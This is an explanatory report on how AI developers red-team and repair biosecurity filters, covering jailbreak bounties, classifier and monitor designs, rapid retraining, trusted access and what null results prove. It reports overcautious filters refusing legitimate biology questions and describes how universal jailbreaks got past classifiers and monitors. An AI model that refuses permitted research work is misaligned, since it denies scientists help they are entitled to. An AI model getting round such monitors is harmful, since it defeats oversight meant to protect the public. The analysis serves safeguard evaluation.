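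The table compares the four designs, using Anthropic's count of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions).

| Design | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
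| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to verify. The evidence for greater security is weaker than it looks from the rates, because the counts are so small. If the final design were as easy to break as the old one, a gap this favourable would appear by chance about 15% of the time. For the exchange classifier, the figure is about 25%. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage design, but experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

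The improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the chemical-weapons filters of early 2025. In the like-for-like table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two middle designs refused less than the final one.

Anthropic tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. It used only exchanges from people whose work had never gone into training the filters, which implies that other red-teamers' work had. So there is at least some evidence that red-teamers' attacks became training material for the filters, unlike for the model's own refusals.

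### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's two-step filter for GPT-5.6 also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. But while Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm, OpenAI's first tier checks only the topic, so a legitimate question about a virus will usually go to the second tier as well. The second tier presumably has to review more requests as a result, but to avoid it, a user would have to disguise the topic of a request and not just make it sound innocent.

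The second tier is a reasoning model that classifies each answer using OpenAI's threat taxonomy. OpenAI compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, its openly available model for classifying text under a written policy.

OpenAI added activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models. Like Anthropic's probe, these classifiers read the model's internal activity. They work alongside the older topic classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the monitor. OpenAI has to train and tune the activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of internal activity differ, so a repair made for Sol may need repeating for Terra.

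OpenAI tested the whole system on difficult biology examples and reported its recall, the share of harmful items it caught:

| What OpenAI measured | Recall in biology |
|---|---|
| Overall | 94.8% |
| Prompts | 87.7% |
| Generations (the model's answers) | 89.7% |

The test set mixed borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real use, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of dangers that hadn't appeared in real use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity helped validate the examples. The system probably does better on blatant requests than on this deliberately hard set. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the examples were jailbreaks, so readers can't tell from the figures how well the filters resist a determined attacker.

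The three numbers also suggest that the checks on prompts and answers often fail together. OpenAI doesn't spell out what "overall" means, but suppose it counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks failed independently, they would both miss only 12.3% × 10.3%, or about 1.3%. The actual figure is 5.2%, about four times as high. When a user disguises the purpose of a prompt, the answer may well obscure it too.

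OpenAI doesn't publish the false-alarm rate alongside these figures. Recall means little without it, because a filter that blocked every question about biology would have a recall of 100%.

### Why a good filter mostly flags innocent people

A hypothetical example shows how much the false-alarm rate matters. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

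| | Malicious | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

The filter catches 95 of the 100 malicious conversations but also flags about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. This happens even though the filter is accurate by most standards, because innocent conversations outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one.

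A second tier can remove many of these false alarms. Suppose a first tier that uses little compute forwards 98 of the malicious conversations and 5% of the innocent ones, about 500,000. A more thorough second tier, which uses more compute, catches 97% of the malicious conversations it receives and wrongly flags 0.2% of the innocent ones. The system still catches 95 malicious conversations, but it flags about 1,000 innocent ones instead of 10,000, and the second tier has to check only 5% of the traffic.

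The second tier's job is harder than it looks from these numbers, because the innocent conversations that reach it are the ones most like attacks. It also can't catch anything the first tier misses, so in the example no improvement to it could raise the total above 98. This is a good reason for OpenAI to let several first-tier classifiers escalate a conversation independently.

At Anthropic's published rates, 10 million exchanges would produce about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If 100 of those exchanges were malicious and the system refused every one, 98% of the refusals would still affect innocent users.

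These refusals fall unevenly, because people who ask about recipes or tax returns will almost never trigger a biology filter. If 1% of the conversations in the example concerned advanced biology, and all 10,000 false alarms fell among them, the single filter would block one biology conversation in ten, even though the average across all conversations would be only 0.1%.

Tests suggest that this concern is justified. In May 2025, Anthropic's new filters blocked the prompt or the answer for 72.3% of the questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic presented this as a measure of how much harmful biology the filters covered, and said it didn't expect them to block every question because the test leaves out clearly hazardous material. But a virologist troubleshooting a legitimate experiment might ask very similar questions, and blocking those would be overrefusal.

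### Choosing a repair

After reviewers confirm a jailbreak, the developer can repair the filters in several ways, or leave them unchanged and act against the accounts involved.

| Repair | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add a quick block for a recognisable pattern | The attack is public and easy to describe | Attackers can reword it |
| Lower the threshold for blocking | The filter gave the attack a suspicious score, but not a high enough one | Blocks more innocent users at once |
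| Retrain the filter on variations of the attack | The attack belongs to a recognisable family | May increase refusals in nearby subjects |
| Rewrite the policy | The filter applied its rules correctly, but the rules left a gap | Needs expert judgement and usually new examples |
| Restrict or ban accounts | A few users are probing persistently | Doesn't close the weakness |
| Redesign the system | The attack exploits how the filters fit together | Takes weeks or months |

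Changing a threshold is the simplest fix, but it can cause the most false alarms. In the invented example, suppose that raising the single filter's recall from 95% to 99% also raised its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. The filter would catch four more malicious conversations and flag about 90,000 more innocent ones. The developer might accept that for a few days while training a better filter, but probably not permanently.

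A policy can forbid too little or too much. A jailbreak may reveal a dangerous kind of help that nobody had listed, while complaints from scientists may show that a forbidden category is too broad. OpenAI revised its policy after private red-teamers' findings on GPT-5.6, but it doesn't say whether the change made the policy stricter or looser.

### How quickly can a filter learn from an attack?

In the research behind Anthropic's fast repairs, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no filter will stop every jailbreak, so a developer should learn from each one quickly. *Rapid Response* tested this approach with six families of attack on three models (GPT-4o and two small open ones). The researchers gave each defence a few successful examples from each family, then measured how well it blocked new attacks.

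The main technique was "jailbreak proliferation", in which a language model takes a known attack and writes many similar ones aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variations for each family of attacks and retrained an input filter on them together with harmless questions. With only one real example from each family, the retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families by 99.6%, and that of altered versions absent from its training data by 93.6%. Refusals of ordinary questions rose only slightly.

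The researchers also tested quick blocks based on text patterns that a language model wrote and refined. These worked well against attacks like those already seen, but lost much more of their effect on altered versions. A developer could reasonably add a pattern block on the first day and replace it after retraining the filter. The number of attack variations used in retraining mattered a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains.

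None of these attacks specifically concerned biology, and the models are now old. Anthropic ran a more relevant test on about 16,000 prompts from its 2024 bounty, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. It split the prompts by date, trained a filter on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting by date imitates the real problem, since a developer has to use past attacks to prepare for future ones. But the later prompts came from the same bounty and probably from many of the same people. They may have kept refining their earlier methods, so a new attacker with a different method could do better.

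Training the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though Anthropic warned that deploying it could take days. The filter had already been wrongly blocking 17.9% of the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the repair raised this to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably reverse the increase.

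Rapid response also depends on detecting the jailbreak. Anthropic looks for jailbreaks through its bounty, outside firms it pays, and offline monitors that examine conversations afterwards. The monitors can be more accurate than the live filters because nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also planned to run them on bounty participants' conversations. It knows these participants are trying to break the filters, so it can check whether the monitors detect their successful attempts.

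Anthropic forecast in May 2025 that, with these measures in place, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The forecast excludes jailbreaks that an attacker keeps secret. Anthropic considered these less likely to cause harm, because the attacker would have to find one well before the bounty participants and everyone else looking for jailbreaks. This argument is weaker now that the UK's AI Security Institute has built software that can find universal jailbreaks automatically.

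In OpenAI's before-and-after case, the success rate of one automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 fell from 10% to 0%. This result is also encouraging but narrower. OpenAI measured it on cybersecurity tasks, so it is not evidence about biology. OpenAI doesn't say which protections stopped the attack or whether they increased refusals of legitimate requests.

### Acting against accounts

A single flagged conversation is a poor reason to ban anyone. In the base-rate example, a developer that banned every flagged user would ban about 105 innocent users for each malicious one. Repeated flags are much better evidence. OpenAI looks at several signals from an account, including repeated attempts to get practical help that its policy doesn't allow. It may also act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation.

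Repeated flags are a less reliable sign of an attacker when the user is a biologist. Suppose a developer reviewed every account with at least three flags in ten conversations, and false alarms occurred independently. A user with the average false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reach three flags about once in 8 million sets of ten conversations. A biologist with a rate of 10% would reach three flags in about 7% of sets, so the developer would end up reviewing many virologists.

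OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is imprecise in subjects where the same work can be beneficial or harmful. It can respond with measures short of a ban, such as inviting the user to apply for trusted access. Business customers can also attach a user identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off a whole company or university.

### Trusted access for biologists

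Trusted access makes false alarms less of a problem by changing who faces the strictest filters. If a developer can verify the scientists who trigger many of the false alarms, it can loosen the filters for them and keep the public ones strict, since loosening the filters for everybody would also help attackers.

OpenAI conceded in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The first version of the programme was for selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considered an institution's governance, including its biosafety and security controls.

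That programme has since become Trusted Access for Biology Research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses. Approval covers OpenAI's main models within an agreed scope, and OpenAI still blocks the most dangerous categories of help.

Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the company would reserve it for organisations that work to improve human health, conduct legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company also pays for access for trusted developers of tools that, for example, detect outbreaks early or model how they spread.

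Anthropic offers similar exemptions to vetted customers it has an established relationship with. Each exemption covers only certain actions by the filters, and Anthropic can switch the filters back on if it suspects misuse.

One objection to these programmes is that they favour established institutions. A university or drug company can document its biosafety controls much more easily than a new laboratory, an independent researcher or a scientist who has just changed jobs. These smaller or newer applicants may have equally legitimate questions but have to keep using the public model, whose filters flag some harmless questions by mistake.

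Another objection is that an institution's good reputation is weak evidence of the intentions of everyone who works there. OpenAI counts insiders among its possible attackers, and the users in Anthropic's five suspected biological cases were working scientists. Someone could also steal an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic considers this unlikely to succeed, but it pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys, especially those belonging to organisations with exemptions.

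Axios reported that an international group of more than 100 scientists had called for restrictions at an earlier stage, through tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems. Trusted access limits who may ask a model about this material, but these controls would limit what the model learns, so they could make it less useful even to the approved laboratories.

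Trusted access is still a better way to deal with false alarms than loosening the filter for everyone, provided that the developer keeps monitoring the accounts it has approved. These accounts are also easier to monitor than anonymous ones, because the developer knows who the customers are and can compare their questions with the project they described.

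## What does a challenge result show about a model's safety?

A challenge result shows how well one version of a model's safeguards held up against a particular group of people with limited time and a fixed set of questions. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how real attackers would behave and where else they could get help. The result is therefore only part of the evidence about a model's safety, and that evidence is no stronger than the assumptions connecting the challenge to real attacks.

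### How results enter a release decision

OpenAI makes this argument in an internal safeguards report. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each one to the safeguards against it, give evidence that those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. The evidence can include results from jailbreak bounties. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards, or advise against release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

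OpenAI publishes system cards but not these reports, so outsiders can't tell how much a bounty result influenced any release.

Anthropic published a redacted version of its equivalent report for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic argued that nobody could yet quantify the risk using real-world statistics, so it set itself a qualitative test. It had to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in those paths. It rejected stricter interpretations, such as guarding against every conceivable path, as disproportionate.

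Under this test, Anthropic could release a model despite a few known jailbreaks if they were hard to find and the company could fix them quickly. A bounty that nobody won would not have been enough on its own, because it is evidence for only one of the argument's premises.

| Premise | Anthropic's main support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need dozens of answers over weeks or months | Consultation with experts | One short session provides enough help |
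| Attackers want the kinds of weapon that the filters cover | Consultation with experts | They choose a different weapon |
| Effective universal jailbreaks are hard to find | Red teaming, including bounties | The live filters are weaker than those tested, or attackers improve |
| Anthropic will notice public jailbreaks | The bounty, monitoring and outside firms | Attackers share them privately |
| Anthropic can fix them quickly | Tests of rapid retraining | The flaw is fundamental and takes months to fix |

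Based on these premises, Anthropic forecast that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The company also considered six other routes an attacker might take: finding a private jailbreak, buying one, exploiting a trusted customer's exemption, stealing the model, using a stolen copy that someone else had released, or piecing together help from harmless-looking questions. Anthropic judged all six unlikely, but it publicly supports this judgment mostly with reasoning rather than test results.

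### The weakest premise

The first premise is the weakest, and the forecast is much less reassuring without it. An attacker who needs help for weeks will be stuck most of the time if they have access on only one day in ten, but one who needs a single day of help can wait for a jailbreak to appear.

Account enforcement depends on the same premise. If each dangerous request had an independent 5% chance of getting the user banned, someone who needed 50 answers would avoid a ban about 8% of the time, while someone who needed three would avoid one 86% of the time.

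Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might use the model to write a good plan quickly and then carry it out without further help, but it provisionally left this possibility out of its main analysis. Its trial with 24 novices gives some reason to take the possibility seriously, because two days with an unprotected model were enough for participants to write significantly better plans.

A plan is far from a weapon, and laboratory work creates problems that a novice can't predict. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most novices failed the core tasks even when they could consult leading models. Anthropic's public demo also suggests that a jailbreak doesn't give instant access to every answer. Participants who already had seven of the eight answers needed at least three more hours of active work to get the last one. For the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback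 from the automated grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

The premise, like the universal criterion, therefore fits novices better than trained people stuck at a single step. Anthropic promised to reassess its argument at least once a year, and to take corrective action within 30 days if a change materially weakened it. It planned to watch for signs such as people paying more for universal jailbreaks on the black market than it paid through the bounty.

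### What Anthropic's policy requires now

The policy behind the 2025 report was stricter than the current one. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace of development.

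For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its protections at least as strong as those of 2025. It lists bug bounties and red teaming among these protections but doesn't specify what results they must produce. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a "strong argument" that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that attackers can't use jailbreaks to get around the safeguards reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

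For novel weapons, the recommended standard also covers well-funded teams. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes. A bounty in which individuals compete for $35,000 is weak evidence about what such a team could do.

Anthropic now presents its arguments in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if the decision depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of other developers.

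Outside review is mandatory if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. It is also mandatory if the Trust requests it, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April. A model that was dangerous only in biology could therefore go without a mandatory outside review unless the Trust requested one.

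Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until it can find potential jailbreaks better than all its bounty participants combined. This is part of its plans for models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic succeeds, the bounty would mainly serve as an outside check on that team.

### What a null result proves

None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty got detailed answers to all ten questions. To see how reassuring this is, suppose each participant had the same independent probability p of succeeding. The chance that all 183 would fail is (1 − p)^183. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

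(1 − p)^183 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/183) ≈ 1.6%

If the true probability were higher than 1.6%, the bounty would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The true probability could be far lower, or even zero, but the result can't rule out that 1% of people would succeed.

That matters because people can copy a jailbreak. If p were 1.6%, the chance of at least one success would be 56% among 50 similar attackers and 81% among 100. A successful attacker could then share the method with people who could never have found it themselves.

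The calculation should also exclude invitees who never attacked the filters, because they provide no evidence about the filters' strength. Anthropic reports that it invited 405 red-teamers, and counting all of them would lower the bound to 0.7%.

A test that someone wins can be as reassuring as one that nobody wins, if more people took part. The public demo produced one universal jailbreak among 339 participants, which gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on the success rate. That is slightly lower than the bound from the 2024 bounty, which nobody won. The two tests used different filters and questions, so this doesn't show that the demo's filters were stronger. Outsiders know neither the number of participants nor the number of winners for OpenAI's bounties, so they can't calculate even a rough bound for them.

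### When future attackers are different

The 1.6% bound applies to future attackers only if they resemble the participants in skill, effort and access.

The participants probably varied a lot in skill. If only 20 of the 183 had a realistic chance of success, the upper bound on the success rate for people as skilled as those 20 would be 14%. Most would-be attackers may be less skilled than the average participant, but they could use a jailbreak that an expert had posted or sold.

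An even bigger problem may be that many people in the 2024 bounty stopped too soon. Participants spent about 16 hours each on average, while everyone who cleared all eight questions in the later demo needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and their average was 50. No success in 3,000 hours is compatible with an average of one success per 1,000 hours, which three people working full time would put in over about two months.

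A challenge result may overstate or understate the risk because real attackers and challenge participants can have different access to the model. A real attacker has to avoid account bans, so the result may overstate the risk from someone using an ordinary account. But the attacker might also have automated tools that the participants lacked, or face weaker filters. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its live filters might be easier to break than those in the demo, because they were smaller and it was aiming for fewer false alarms.

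Developers also keep changing their filters after release. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions at launch, and an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%. Any null result from before the update would be weaker evidence about the current filters.

### When testers find flaws and the developer fixes them

A challenge that finds successful attacks is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's repairs after AISI's seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent made the product safer, but did not show how hard it would be to find an eighth. A developer that reports only that it has fixed every known flaw could have one flaw left or hundreds.

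The most direct way to test a repair is to have a new team attack the system and record how long they take to succeed. AISI did something close to this in its later work on GPT-5, where it still found universal attacks but needed sophisticated techniques.

Developers could also estimate how many flaws remain from how often testers find the same ones, as ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Suppose one team finds eight flaws and another finds six, four of which the first team had also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 12. Together they found ten, leaving about two. If they had only one flaw in common, the same method would suggest a total of 48, with 35 still to find.

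This method tends to underestimate the total, because both teams are likely to find the flaws that are easiest to find. It also requires the teams to work independently. But a bounty already generates some of the data, since reviewers have to identify duplicates before they pay anyone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published this data.

Developers can reply that they never promised to remove every flaw. When Anthropic adopted its 2025 standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the company aimed to end that. A safeguard can reduce risk by making attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, even if a skilled team can get past it.

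Teran was similarly favourable in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Teran praised OpenAI for treating the model as High without definitive evidence of danger, and for its detailed system card and extensive outside red teaming. According to Teran, an attacker would depend on the model for a long time, which would give OpenAI time to detect a pattern of misuse and intervene.

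However, Teran left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user. The praise is therefore mostly for OpenAI's process and doesn't answer the objection about the next flaw. OpenAI could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many dangerous answers red-teamers typically obtain before its normal enforcement would ban them.

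### Routes that a challenge leaves untested

A real attacker might avoid clearly forbidden questions, ask many innocent ones and combine the answers. Anthropic considers this unlikely to work because it designed its filters to block such attempts, but its 2025 report gives no separate test result for them. A developer could test this by giving participants a harmful goal, letting them choose their own questions and having experts judge everything they collected.

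A result from one product surface may not apply to another, particularly when a partner company hosts the model with different safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how the model would meet the same standard in these environments. Anthropic did so but kept the details confidential. It also promised to test its safeguards for consistency across surfaces and to review them before offering a model in a new way.

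A chatbot challenge does not test specialised biological design models. Developers train these models on biological data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and scientists use them to design molecules or genomes. The Hindustan Times reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design 16 working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). A chatbot's refusals do not restrict a design model that a user can run separately.

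In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could carry out initial interactions with specialised biological tools, which could lower the expertise people need to use them. The researchers recommended targeted tests of the agents' ability to design things. A challenge made up of written questions would not measure that ability.

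Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research organisation, is more concerned about openly available biological tools and data than about the proprietary ones that drug companies already restrict. But she also told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

### Open-weight models

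Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and modify it, so its developer can't enforce filters, ban accounts or fix a jailbreak on those copies. In a 2026 interview with RAND, Guerra said her team had tested several of these models and found them comparable in capability to leading closed models. She said removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and she thought many capable actors could do it.

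*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family was evaluated with all four of the approaches the paper proposes, and most were evaluated with none of them.

Open-weight models therefore limit how much a closed model's safeguards can protect the public, as do competing models that are easy to jailbreak. The best closed models may stay more capable for some time, but each new open-weight model could reduce the benefit of earlier safeguards on closed models.

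OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Guerra points out that getting information is only one small step towards an attack. To add barriers outside the model, her team recommends controlling access to information, screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly enough to deter attackers. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state programme. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies have also urged the US to make DNA screening mandatory, but the Hindustan Times reported in October 2026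 that Congress had not yet passed such a law.

### Measuring uplift with the safeguards on

Uplift studies often test a model without some of its protections. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) proposes testing biology assistants with their safeguards switched on. Despite its title, the study measures changes in test results rather than in what people can do, and Mahato does not claim that the safeguards reduce biological risk.

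Mahato's method follows each question through two stages. The model's provider may refuse the question. If it doesn't, a separate filter can allow the answer, add a warning, remove parts of the answer or refuse. The method uses pairs of benign and dual-use questions and defines selectivity as the intervention rate on the dual-use questions minus the rate on the benign ones. Total selectivity is the provider's contribution plus what the filter adds.

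Suppose the provider refuses 60 of 100 dual-use questions and 5 of 100 benign ones, for a selectivity of 55 percentage points. The filter then blocks ten more questions of each kind. Total selectivity is still 55 points, so the filter has added no selectivity and has blocked ten more harmless questions. Someone who looked only at the final results, without separating the provider's refusals from the filter's, might credit the filter with all 55 points.

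Mahato tested six combinations of model and filter. Two passed, but in neither did the filter improve selectivity. Passing required positive selectivity and intervention on no more than 20% of legitimate questions, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Both passing combinations used the same Claude Opus model, whose provider refusals alone gave a selectivity of 55.3 points. One filter left that figure unchanged, and the other reduced it by 4.3 points.

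Both combinations remained selective on 104 new pairs of questions, but they intervened too often on benign ones, with upper bounds of 51.8% and 40.9% against a 20% limit. In an earlier part of the study, provider refusals alone affected 33.1% of legitimate questions for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Gemini 3.5. Adding a filter could not bring Claude's figure below 20%, because a filter can't reverse a refusal.

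Mahato also tested whether AI graders could tell what dangerous information remained in an answer. None of the graders met the study's preset standards across 7,200 judgments. The method can therefore show that a safeguard intervened, but not that it removed the dangerous content.

Anthropic's trial with 24 novices was more relevant to a release decision because it measured what people achieved. A larger trial could use the live safeguards and the best jailbreak from the latest bounty.

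### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess several risks, including chemical and biological ones, and to send the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

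California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

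None of these rules requires a bounty or sets a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. A developer could probably comply with all of them without publishing how many people attacked its model or how many succeeded.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. According to the government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, it will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly in computing, model credits and access to their models. The lab's first tasks are to improve early detection of biological threats and speed up development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

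The Hindustan Times also reports that the lab aims to ensure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. But testing company safeguards is not among its first tasks, and because the lab depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for much of its support, it would be poorly placed to judge their models independently. That work remains with AISI, which received extra funding in the same announcement, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*.
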